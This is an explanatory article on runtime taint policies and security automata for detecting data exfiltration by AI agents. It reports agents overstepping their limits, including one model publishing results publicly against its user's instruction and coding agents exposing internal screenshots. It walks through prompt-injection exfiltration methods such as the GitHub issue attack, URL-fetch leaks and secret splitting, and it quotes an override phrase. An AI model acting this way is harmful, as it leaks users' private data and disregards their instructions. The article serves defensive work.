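# Automaton-based taint policies for detecting data exfiltration by AI agents

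## Why checking one tool call at a time misses exfiltration

An automaton-based taint policy is a security rule that limits where an AI agent can send data. A program running alongside the agent records when the agent accesses a protected source, such as a private folder, and reports a violation if the agent then tries to send something to an outside recipient. The rule has to cover the whole run because an agent can leak data through a series of steps that are each permitted on their own.

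Here, an agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. The developer gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that posts a comment. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the application around the model decides whether to carry out each request. If the application runs the tool, it adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before choosing its next call. A security check can therefore sit between the request and its execution.

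The trace is the ordered record of one run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool results in the trace, but not the model's internal reasoning. A taint policy needs only a sequence of events, where each event is one recorded step, such as a read or a send.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Everything the model reads arrives as text in the same conversation, whether it came from the user or from a stranger's web page. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to the model's inability to reliably distinguish instructions that carry authority from untrusted content. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent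 to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. If the agent complies, the result is exfiltration, the movement of protected data to a recipient who has no right to it.

### The public issue and the private repository

A case on GitHub shows the problem most clearly. Many developers store their code on GitHub, in repositories that can be public or private. In a typical public repository, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request), and others can comment on it. Agents access GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models.

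Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post of June 2026, describes the attack with invented names. A malicious user, sofiagarcia, opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private repository, contoso/core, to appear in a comment. An agent working for another user, who has access to contoso/core, picks up the issue. It then makes three calls:

1. It reads the issue in the public repository. Anyone may do that.
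2. It reads content in contoso/core. Its user has access, and the agent acts on that user's behalf.
3. It posts a comment on the public issue. Commenting on issues is part of the job.

GitHub's permissions allow all three calls. The leak exists only in the sequence of calls, and their order matters. If the agent posts its comment before it reads contoso/core, the comment cannot contain anything private.

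Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on demo repositories with Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. The user only asked the agent to look at the open issues of a public Pac-Man project. The agent found the planted issue, fetched data from the user's private repositories and published it in a public pull request (a proposed code change), including the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Invariant Labs stress that the server's code had no flaw and that no tool was malicious. Willison's commentary on the demonstration, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the danger to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported the same flow, from public issue to private file to public comment, in one configuration of GitHub's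 own Agentic Workflows. Levi works for a security vendor, but he published the workflow runs along with the claim.

A check on single calls could have stopped this leak by forbidding the agent to comment on public issues or to read private repositories, but either ban would also block much of what people want a coding agent to do. The check could instead inspect the text of the comment. That helps catch data in a recognisable format, such as a password or an access key, but a sentence about someone moving abroad looks like any other sentence without a record of the earlier call that read it from a private file.

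Asking the user to approve each call shifts the same problem onto a person. Claude Desktop asks by default, but Invariant Labs observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Stricter instructions to the model are also a weak security boundary, because they can work on one model and fail on another. In a small experiment (120 sessions), Dong and colleagues gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models a synthetic user profile, a policy on which fields the model could pass on, and a memo claiming that the protected fields were required. Protected data appeared in the proposed tool calls in 66.7% of sessions at the weakest of four levels of privacy instruction and in 26.7% at the strongest. At the strongest level, the two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing, while the three Claude configurations leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

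Kekatos and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when rules check only the current call. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, against rules of the form "no payment without an earlier approval". The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules effectively fired on the type of call alone. On the banking tasks, they fired in 97.4% of the successful attacks but also in 79.2% of the harmless runs. Legitimate and fraudulent payments use the same type of call, and the information that distinguishes them, such as where the payee's details came from, is earlier in the trace. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that some existing rule engines keep state between calls and, with enough custom code, can encode a check on a finite history, but they object that developers end up rewriting that code for every application.

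Some leaks need only one call. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the protected profile was already in the conversation when the run began, and one well-formed call was enough to send it out. Ordinary tool permissions did not help there, because they control whether an agent may use a tool, but not which data it may pass to the tool. A policy must also count the initial loading of data as an event, or its record will start after the protected data has already entered the conversation.

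### The parts of a taint policy

A source is an event that brings protected or untrusted data into the agent's reach. The GitHub case has two sources, reading the stranger's issue and reading contoso/core. A sink is an event through which data can leave or do harm, such as the public comment. Taint marks data, a file or a whole session as possibly derived from a given source. A label is the mark's value, and it describes either confidentiality (how secret the data is) or integrity (how far anyone can trust it). Microsoft labels the issue "untrusted" and the content of contoso/core "private". An automaton is a machine with states and transitions that takes in events one by one and reports when it reaches a forbidden state. A monitor is the running program that feeds events to the automaton and acts on the result, for instance by blocking the comment before GitHub receives it.

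The session starts with no taint. After the agent reads the issue, the automaton moves to the "untrusted" state, and after the agent reads contoso/core, it moves to the "untrusted and private" state. Microsoft's policy forbids posting to a public channel in that state, so the third call produces a violation. An agent that works only in public repositories or only in private ones never reaches that state, so it finishes its task without interruption.

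Authors differ on how broadly to define "source". *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) limits it to tools whose results may contain attacker-controlled content, which would include the issue but not contoso/core. A broader definition is more useful for exfiltration because it also covers the private file, which must not leak.

Most of these ideas are much older than agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of work on tracing what agents do, lists Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow among the foundations. A lattice here is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive, with a rule for combining any two. Data derived from two sources takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each source's label. If the only labels are "public" and "private", a text that draws on both kinds of data is private. A label can also be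 a list of permitted readers, and the combined label is then the overlap of the lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

Taint tracking passes such labels along as a running program copies data. Costa and colleagues cite web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracked data on phones, as systems that use this kind of tracking to prevent exfiltration. The monitor descends from the reference monitor of computer security, a component that checks every request before it takes effect. Dong and colleagues built a monitor for agents that checks the purpose, destination and individual data fields of each tool call before it runs. Tracking data through a language model has no good precedent. A tracker can follow a value through a program's variables, but nobody can yet say precisely which parts of a long conversation shaped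 a given sentence, so Costa and colleagues let the model's output inherit the labels of everything the model was given.

### Three causes of a leak

The GitHub attack begins with an injected instruction, and most research on agents that leak data assumes an attacker who injects instructions. An agent can also leak data by pursuing an aim its user did not set or by making an ordinary mistake.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model, told to post its results only to the company's Slack, published them in a public GitHub repository instead. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results there, and the model followed that request over its user's instruction. Nobody had attacked it. OpenAI says of a different run that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to an outcome no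 one would have approved. Checking each call separately can therefore miss an unacceptable sequence even when there is no attacker.

Ordinary mistakes may be the most common cause of exfiltration, though nobody seems to have counted. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) covers an investigation by Glow Labs into developers who had asked coding agents to show that a user interface fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for a pull request only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so to fulfil the request some of them put the screenshots in public repositories where a reviewer could open them. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records. When the researchers reproduced the behaviour in a test project, the agent explained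 that the images had to be hosted somewhere else, so it had created a new public repository.

Microsoft describes a less obvious leak. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya's email previews the quarterly sales, and Marco's asks about the numbers, which he isn't yet allowed to see. An agent that has read both might well mention the figures in its reply to Marco. If each email is labeled with the people allowed to read it, Priya's is labeled {Alex, Priya} and Marco's {Alex, Marco}. The reply draws on both emails, so its label is the intersection, {Alex}, and the agent isn't allowed to send it to Marco on its own.

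In all of these cases, a source-to-sink rule gives the same verdict whatever the agent's reason for acting, because it checks only whether private data has come in and is about to go out to people who aren't allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues make the corresponding point about their confidentiality rule, which does not stop an attacker from steering the agent but does limit what the attacker can get out of it. Not depending on the cause is a considerable advantage, because the cause is often hard to establish even afterwards. A monitor can block the post without anyone first determining whether OpenAI's model was pursuing an aim of its own or had only given the wrong document priority.

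This advantage depends on what triggers the rule, however. Microsoft's rule for the GitHub case fires only when both the untrusted and private labels are present. Costa and colleagues justify this type of rule by assuming that a release of private data is intentional if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. The screenshots are a counterexample. Help Net Security's account of them involves no injected text, only agents working on their own companies' software. If those sessions contained nothing untrusted, a rule that requires untrusted content would not have fired when the billing records went out. To stop leaks of that kind, the rule has to block the public sink based on the private label alone. This stricter rule also blocks a developer who wants to publish something from a private repository. The developer then needs declassification, an authorised step that lowers the label so that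 the data may go out.

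## Choosing the sources, the sinks and the events to record

The policy writer first lists every tool the agent can call and classifies each as a source, a sink, both or neither. A tool can be a source through its results and a sink through its arguments. The classification usually depends on more than the tool itself. In the GitHub case, the agent can read a stranger's issue and a company's private code through the same server, and only the repository named in the call distinguishes the two reads. So the policy must also specify which argument or result field determines the classification, and the monitor must record that field in every event.

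The table below does this for the GitHub agent and adds a few other tools coding agents typically have. "Visibility" means whether a repository is public or private.

| Tool | Role | What decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an issue or a file | Source | Visibility of the repository | Public: the result is untrusted. Private: the result is private. |
| Post a comment or upload a file | Sink | Visibility of the repository | Public: anyone can read it. Private: the repository's members can. |
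| Create a repository | Sink | Visibility setting in the call | If public, anyone can read its name, its description and all later uploads. |
| Fetch a web page | Source and sink | Host in the web address | The result is untrusted, and the host receives the address. |
| Run a shell command | Source and sink | No single field | The command may read or send anything within the agent's reach. |
| Read the clock | Neither | Nothing | No label changes. |

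For reads, the monitor can get the labels from the server. Microsoft worked with GitHub to extend GitHub's MCP server so that it can attach labels to its results. For a sink, the monitor needs this information before the call runs. A call that posts a comment includes the repository's name but not its visibility, so the monitor has to look that up. It must check each time because an owner can make a private repository public.

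The arguments of a sink also serve different purposes. In a comment, the repository and issue number determine who will read it, and the text carries the data. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which searches the code of MCP servers for dangerous data flows, ties each sink rule to a specific library call and to the argument positions that matter. For exfiltration, it is safest to assume that any free-text argument, including a title or a file name, can carry data. When the same server code handles several operations, *Unsafe by Flow* tracks only the arguments of the operation that the call selects. A policy similarly needs one row per operation. Otherwise, a tool that can both read and post issues would count as a sink every time it read one.

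### Confidential sources and untrusted sources

Papers on agent security use the word "source" in two senses. A confidentiality source brings in data that must not leak, while an integrity source brings in content that an attacker may have written and that must not steer the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corporate database, whose contents are confidential and trusted, and the public web, whose contents are public and untrusted. An inbox is usually a source in both senses, since it holds private correspondence and almost anyone can write to it.

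The difference matters when borrowing a published list. *Ghost in the Agent* includes a catalogue of sources and sinks from 20 agent frameworks, compiled for NeuroTaint, a tool that audits recorded runs. The catalogue uses the integrity sense. Most of its sources are web searches, page scrapers, document retrieval, browser tools and memory. Internal file reads and internal knowledge-base searches are grouped as "Trusted/Internal". The sample policy file omits them and lists only web search, email reading and memory retrieval.

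Detecting exfiltration calls for nearly the opposite priorities. The agent can repeat most web search results to anyone, because the text was already public. The internal file read, which the sample file omits, is the source that most needs protection.

The list of sinks changes less. The NeuroTaint catalogue includes emails, web requests, Slack messages, support tickets, calendar events and code uploads, all of which can carry data to other people. It also lists code execution and report writing. Code execution always belongs on an integrity list because running an attacker's code does harm even if no data leaves, and it belongs on an exfiltration list because code can open a network connection. Writing a report to a local folder releases data only if other people can open the folder, but the monitor still has to record the write, or the label will be missing when the agent reads the file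 later.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily the two senses can be confused. An agent saves to its memory a document containing a confidential revenue forecast, and days later it includes the figures in an operations report. The paper presents the document as malicious, but the quoted text contains no instruction, only a number that some readers of the report may have no right to see. Separate labels for confidentiality and integrity can describe this document accurately, as private and perhaps also untrusted. A single "tainted" label would lose this distinction, and the choice between the next two rules depends on it.

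### Whether the rule should require untrusted content

An author can write the rule against exfiltration in two ways:

- **Rule A:** after the agent has read private data, it may not send anything to the public.
- **Rule B:** after the agent has read both private data and untrusted content, it may not send anything to the public.

Under Rule B, the two reads can come in either order, as long as both come before the send. A post on tool annotations by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) mentions a version of each rule. One is a policy that blocks tools that communicate externally once a session has accessed private data. The other is a request from a reader of Willison's newsletter for software that prevents all three parts of the lethal trifecta from combining in one run.

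Both rules stop the attack on contoso/core. They differ when no untrusted input has arrived. Rule B then allows the send, so it can miss leaks like the screenshots that Glow Labs found, but it also lets a developer publish release notes about a feature whose code is still in a private repository. Rule B cannot allow the notes and block the screenshots, because in both runs the monitor records only a private read followed by a public send.

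Rule B also depends on a complete list of untrusted sources. It would have caught OpenAI's model posting its results on GitHub only if the policy's author had labelled the public benchmark's pages untrusted. The GitHub server's labels have a similar gap because they mark everything in a private repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into that repository, an instruction hidden in the report would not count as untrusted. Rule A avoids this problem because it needs only the private sources and the sinks.

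The extra freedom under Rule B also shrinks as a session goes on. If the monitor labels the session as a whole, a coding agent that opens one web page or public issue is untrusted for the rest of the session, during which Rule B forbids exactly what Rule A forbids.

Microsoft's own examples follow different rules. Its sample policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program, follows Rule B and allows any message the agent writes in a trusted context, whoever belongs to the channel. Microsoft calls the principle robust declassification, meaning that an agent may release data more widely only when nothing untrusted could have prompted the release. But Microsoft judges the reply to Marco only by the lists of permitted readers, which is closer to Rule A. If Alex's inbox counted as trusted, the Teams policy would let the agent post the same sales figures to a channel that Marco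 reads.

An author can apply a different rule to each kind of data. Rule A suits data whose release is almost never routine, such as customer records and access keys, with declassification for the exceptions. Rule B is more reasonable for ordinary source code in a company that publishes a lot of it. To help choose, the author can count the legitimate runs in old traces where a public send followed a private read, which is roughly the number of runs that Rule A would have interrupted.

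### Who receives the data

A sink rule for email has to check the recipient's address as well as the tool and the text. Emailing a confidential document to a colleague who already has it discloses nothing new, but sending the same email to a journalist leaks the document.

Where labels are lists of permitted readers, every recipient must be on the list. If Priya had copied Marco on her email about the quarterly sales, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. Intersecting this with the label of Marco's own email, {Alex, Marco}, would give {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could reply to him without asking. The monitor must also check the CC and BCC fields, since anyone listed there receives the message too.

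Some calls don't name their recipients. A call that posts to a Teams channel, for example, contains only the channel's identifier. In an untrusted context, Microsoft's policy therefore compares the channel's current members with the permitted readers. If some members aren't permitted readers, the policy names them and asks the user to decide. Microsoft lets a policy make such lookups only through tools that change nothing and contact nobody outside the server, so that the lookup itself can't leak data. Anyone can read a public channel, so it needs no lookup and may receive only public data.

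Many organisations have no reader lists for their documents. As a substitute, Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that flags any email the agent sends to someone who has not appeared earlier in the trace as a contact, participant or sender. An attacker can plant a line that looks like a directory entry, so they tightened the rule to accept only recipients returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made. The rule helps against an outside attacker because it separates strangers from acquaintances, but it cannot determine whether an acquaintance may see a particular document. It would let the agent send the sales figures to Marco, whose email is in the inbox.

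For web requests, the recipient is the host, and the usual check is a list of approved hosts. This works well for a company's own servers but badly for sites where anyone can open an account. Most coding agents need access to GitHub, which is where the internal screenshots ended up. On such a site, the monitor also has to check the account or repository that receives the data.

### Sinks that look like reads

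Fetching a web page also sends data, because the agent's computer sends the page's address to a server. The address can contain extra text, which the server's owner can read.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a malicious page can exploit this. They built an agent on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and put synthetic secrets in its conversation. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the application automatically loaded a preview of it. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They varied whether the instructions were in the page's title, description, body or link text, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30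 times.

The researchers' server received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). When the instructions asked for a single request, the rate was at least 96.7% in every combination. When they asked for four pieces, the rate ranged from 60% to 90%, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for a small model to follow. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check on that answer would have missed them. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

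These conditions favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) was minimal, and nothing filtered the page's text. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only this one. The 88.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current product would leak. The experiment is better evidence that a fetch tool belongs on the list of sinks, even though most people would call it read-only.

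In a separate test of defences, with 30 runs for each, the undefended agent leaked data every time. A system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content reduced the leak rate to 66.7%. Tagging the content as untrusted had no effect on its own, but using both measures reduced the rate to 56.7%. With a list of four approved hosts, the agent still attempted a leak in every run, but the list blocked every attempt. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's host that was clearly off the list, and they note that a real attacker could use a compromised legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one.

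Splitting the secret into pieces can get it past a filter that looks for a complete key, since a four-character piece looks like ordinary technical data. Splitting doesn't affect a rule based on where the data came from, which is partly why Lan and colleagues recommend taint tracking.

Links in the agent's answer can also be sinks. If the answer includes an image address, the chat window may load the image automatically and send the address to its host, without any tool call. Microsoft suggests treating displayed links as public channels unless their host is on an approved list. Search queries are sinks too. Costa and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to observe the effects of a public web search, for example in a website's visitor statistics.

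The trace has to include the model's tool calls, the initial loading of data, and anything else the application does around the model, such as previewing a link or displaying the final answer. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, neither the private data nor the untrusted content arrived through a tool call. The secret was in the conversation from the start, and the application loaded the preview on its own. A monitor limited to the model's tool calls would have recorded only the outgoing request, and neither Rule A nor Rule B would have fired. For each event, the monitor must record its position in the run, the tool and operation, the field that determines the classification, any recipient, and the labels on any incoming data. Kekatos and colleagues propose a fuller record of twelve fields.

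### Names, descriptions and tools nobody has classified

Classifying tools by name is unreliable, though it saves time when a server offers dozens of them. Kekatos and colleagues searched for approvals with the keyword "ack", which also matched tools with "Slack" in their names. Better matching would fix that error, but the larger problem is that names leave out necessary information. The name "read file" doesn't show whose file it is, and "fetch" doesn't indicate that the tool sends anything out.

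Descriptions are better evidence, at least for untrusted sources. The system in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out where an attacker's text could enter, given only the names, descriptions and parameters that servers publish. In a test on 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, it flagged 94 of the 95 tools that human evaluators confirmed were vulnerable to prompt injection, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. It tends to flag too many tools, which is tolerable for a first draft that a person will check. Zhang and colleagues also found that 92.3% of the tools they examined passed outside data to the model without cleaning it, so a policy author should assume that outside text arrives with any planted instructions intact. The method does not identify confidential sources. For those, the policy author needs to know the organisation's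 data, because a file tool's description is the same whichever folders it opens.

Tool descriptions often contain little information. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the published details of 1,856 tools from 100 servers. About 65% of the tools were described only by their basic function. Only 234 declared the structure of their results, which a policy author needs to base a label on a particular result field. Only 325 carried annotations, the protocol's optional hints about a tool's behaviour.

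The current hints cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open set of outside parties. None covers whether the tool returns private data, although GitHub and OpenAI had drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity by March 2026. The Model Context Protocol maintainers also warn against relying on hints from an unknown server, because it could label a tool read-only when the tool actually deletes files.

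Microsoft suggests using the hints to set defaults. The monitor always allows a tool that only reads and has no outside contacts, allows a tool that reads from outside only if its arguments are public, and may ask the user about destructive tools. These examples don't cover posting a comment, which adds something without destroying anything. For missing labels, Microsoft proposes marking the results of tools with outside contacts as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private. If the GitHub server's reading tool has outside contacts and requires a login, even a single public issue gets both labels, and both rules then forbid the agent to comment on the issue it has just read. Recording the repository's visibility avoids this over-tainting, which means marking data as derived from a source when it is not.

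A new tool may arrive unclassified. Treating it as neither source nor sink would let data leave through it unchecked. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe attacks in which a tool hijacks an agent's normal workflow and collects private information from its other tasks, so the policy's author can't assume that an unfamiliar tool sees only what its own job requires. The cautious default is to treat the tool's results as private and untrusted and its arguments as public. But then one call to a harmless unit converter would block every public send for the rest of the run, and users would soon want to switch the monitor off.

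It is usually better to withhold a new tool from the agent until someone has classified it, although this takes work. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that assigns their labels, and write or choose a policy for the tool. Someone has to repeat this work when the server's owner changes what a tool does or adds a parameter that names a new recipient, because the old classification may then be wrong.

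## Writing the rule as an automaton

With the sources and sinks settled, the monitor can sort every recorded event into one of a few kinds. Rule A, which forbids a public send after a private read, needs three kinds: private reads, public sends and everything else. Rule B, which forbids the send only if an untrusted read also came before it, needs a fourth kind for untrusted reads.

A finite automaton turns the sequence of events into a verdict. It has five parts:

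- a finite set of states, Q
- a set of event kinds, Σ
- a start state, q₀
- a transition function, δ, which gives the next state for every pair of a state and an event kind
- a violation state, which no event can leave

When the automaton is in state q and an event e arrives, it moves to δ(q, e) and discards the event. The state must therefore contain anything the rule will need later.

Writing security rules this way comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The paper's opening example is close to Rule A and forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Schneider's diagram has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and no violation state. The "file read" state has no transition for a send, and the monitor terminates a program that attempts a step without a transition. An explicit violation state gives the same verdict and also works for a monitor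 that only logs violations and lets the run continue.

### Two transition tables and three runs

In the tables below, each row is a current state, and each cell gives the state that follows. This is Rule A:

| Current state | Private read | Public send | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | tainted | clean | clean |
| tainted | tainted | violation | tainted |
| violation | violation | violation | violation |

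Rule B needs two more states, because it has to distinguish which of the two reads has happened:

| Current state | Untrusted read | Private read | Public send | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing read | only untrusted read | only private read | nothing read | nothing read |
| only untrusted read | only untrusted read | both read | only untrusted read | only untrusted read |
| only private read | both read | only private read | only private read | only private read |
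| both read | both read | both read | violation | both read |
| violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |

Here are both automata on the GitHub attack:

| Event | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | clean | nothing read |
| Read the public issue | clean | only untrusted read |
| Read contoso/core | tainted | both read |
| Comment on the public issue | violation | violation |

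A harmless run can contain the same three calls in a different order:

| Event | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | clean | nothing read |
| Read the public issue | clean | only untrusted read |
| Comment on the public issue | clean | only untrusted read |
| Read contoso/core | tainted | both read |

Neither automaton reports a violation, although both end in a state that rules out further public comments. But when a developer publishes release notes for a feature in a private repository, Rule A goes from clean to tainted to violation. Rule B goes from "nothing read" to "only private read" and stays there when the notes are published.

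Some events belong to two kinds. Reading an email can be both a private read and an untrusted read, and the monitor can feed these to the automaton in either order. A web fetch is both a public send and an untrusted read, and the monitor should check the send before it records the read. Otherwise, an agent that has read private data would violate Rule B by fetching its first web page, even though the page cannot have influenced the request.

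### The same rule as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Its past-time operators look back along the trace. "Once p" (written O p) is true at a step if p held at that step or at any earlier one, and "previously p" (Y p) is true if p held one step before. With G for "at every step", Rule A becomes:

G (public send → ¬ Y O private read)

In words, whenever there is a public send, there must not have been a private read at any earlier step.

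The formula becomes an automaton because "once" has a simple recursive definition. A private read has happened by step i if it happens at step i, or if it had already happened by step i − 1. The monitor therefore needs a single bit, t, which starts at 0. For each event it does two things in order:

1. If the event is a public send and t = 1, it reports a violation.
2. If the event is a private read, it sets t to 1.

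The two values of t are the clean and tainted states. Rule B has two "once" terms, one for private reads and one for untrusted reads, so it needs two bits, which give it four states before a violation. In general, each past-time operator requires one bit, no matter how long the run is.

Many tools accept only forward-looking operators. In that style, Rule A becomes "after a private read, there must be no public send from the next step onwards". Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use progression, which replaces the formula after each event with what remains to be checked. If φ is the forward-looking version of Rule A, a private read turns φ into "φ, and never a public send". A public send then turns that into "false". These are the only three formulas that appear, and they correspond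 to the states clean, tainted and violation.

The automaton for a forward-looking formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. In Winkler and colleagues' benchmarks, the automaton method timed out on large formulas. Progression handled 18% more of the benchmarks, although the automata were about twice as fast where both methods finished. A taint policy can mostly avoid this problem if it is written as many short rules. Schneider recommends the same structure because a single large policy is hard to understand. The monitor runs one small automaton per rule and rejects an event if any of them rejects it.

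### Approvals, limits and recipients

A company may want separate marks for different kinds of data, such as customer records, source code and access keys. With k independent marks, the session can carry any of 2^k combinations, so ten marks give 1,024 states before any violation. The monitor can store the marks as ten bits, so nobody needs to write out a table of all the states. Schneider describes such automata with variables and guarded commands. Each command pairs a condition with an update, such as "if the event reads customer records, set the customer bit." Marks that form a strict order, such as public, internal and secret, need even less storage because the monitor keeps only the highest level reached.

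Declassification needs a transition that loosens the rule. The simplest version sends the automaton from tainted back to clean when a user approves a release, but this is too generous. The private text is still in the conversation, so one approved comment would open the way for any number of unapproved ones. A safer design adds a state in which the agent may make one send:

| Current state | Private read | User approves a release | Public send |
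|---|---|---|---|
| clean | tainted | clean | clean |
| tainted | tainted | release approved | violation |
| release approved | tainted | release approved | tainted |

Each approval covers one send. It also expires if the agent reads new private data, because the user did not know about that data when approving. The monitor should also check that the text and recipient match what the user approved. A full reset to clean makes sense only when the agent can no longer access the private data, for instance in a new conversation that inherits none of the old text or files.

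Approvals can expire after a set number of steps or seconds. The automaton can track a limit in steps with a counter in its state. Limits in seconds are harder. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but not the clock, so it cannot enforce a rule that the passage of time alone can break, such as "The agent must delete its copy within 60 seconds." It can enforce "No release more than ten minutes after the approval," because only a send can break that rule and the monitor can block the send. Taint itself should rarely expire, because an injected instruction could tell the agent to wait until the taint expires.

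Limits on counts can be written similarly. If the agent may make at most m public sends after a private read, the automaton needs m + 3 states: clean, tainted with 0 to m sends so far, and violation. Setting m to 0 gives Rule A again. A limit on sends is weak protection for small secrets. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, one web request could carry the whole secret. But limiting how many customer records an agent may read does reduce the damage from a leak.

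When labels list permitted readers, the verdict depends on the recipient, so the monitor can run a separate copy of Rule A for each person. In each copy, "private read" means reading something that person may not see. In Microsoft's email example, Marco's automaton moves to tainted when the agent reads Priya's email, and Priya's does the same when the agent reads Marco's. After both reads, the agent must ask Alex before writing to either of them, which is the same result as intersecting the two emails' reader lists.

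If the monitor creates these automata only when a recipient first appears, it can miss earlier reads. For example, if the agent first writes to Zoe at the end of the run, her new automaton starts in the clean state even though the agent has already read two emails she isn't allowed to see. The monitor has to either replay the earlier events for her or keep the intersected reader list and check every recipient against it.

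*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, handles rules about particular objects by pairing each automaton state with values recorded from earlier calls. Two runs in the same state can therefore have different permitted next calls, because their earlier calls involved different data.

### Following copies between files

All the automata so far treat the session as one container, so they miss a simple way to exfiltrate data. An agent can call one tool to copy a private file to a new name, then another to upload the copy to a public site. If the copy tool returns only "done", the model has never seen the contents, the session has no private read on record, and Rule A allows the upload.

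The monitor must therefore track which files contain private data, and no fixed number of states is enough for that. Suppose an automaton has 1,000 states and the agent is working with ten files. Any subset of the ten may contain private data, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible subsets. The agent can produce each one by copying private or public text over the files. At least two subsets must leave the automaton in the same state, and some file contains private data in one case but not in the other. If the agent uploads that file, the automaton gives the same verdict in both cases, and one of the verdicts is wrong. An automaton with more states fails in the same way once the agent creates enough files, because each new file doubles the number of subsets.

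The solution is to store a map from each file to its label and let events update it:

- Copying file a over file b gives b the label of a.
- Appending a to b gives b the combined label of both.
- Renaming a file moves its label, and deleting the file removes it.
- When the model writes a file, the file takes the session's label.
- When the model reads a file, the session takes on the file's label too.
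- Uploading a file to a public place is a violation if its label is private.

Suppose keys.txt is private. The agent copies it to a.txt, copies a.txt to b.txt, and then overwrites a.txt with a public readme file. It may now upload a.txt, but uploading b.txt is a violation. *Tether* (2026) similarly forbids uploading a copy of a sensitive file if the copy has not been rewritten since. Whether a rewrite should clear the file's taint label depends on where the new text came from. If the model has read keys.txt and writes a.txt itself, the new text may well contain the keys.

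A monitor with such a map is no longer a finite automaton, since the map can grow without limit. It still fits Schneider's definition of a security automaton, which allows a countably infinite set of states, because each possible map is one state. In one of his examples, the state is a whole access-control table, and users and objects can be added and removed. He accepts that a real computer has finite memory but expects realistic policies to need little of it. That seems right for file labels, because the monitor only has to store entries for files that are not public.

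### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider also worked out which policies a monitor can enforce at all if it observes the steps of one run and can do nothing except stop it. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it. The run may end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
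3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no point at which to stop it.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, in the technical sense that some bad thing never happens. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a safety property almost identical to Rule A. It is the set of all traces t with no steps i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write. In Basin and colleagues' (2012) terms, this rule is a history-based access-control policy, and all such policies are enforceable in Schneider's sense. "The agent must eventually delete its copy of the file" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not yet deleted the copy might still do so.

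The conditions limit what a monitor of this kind could achieve, and an actual monitor may achieve less. Schneider's rule about files and messages works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, and he warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. The program must also be unable to alter the automaton, so a monitor for a coding agent with a shell should not keep the taint bit in a file the agent can edit.

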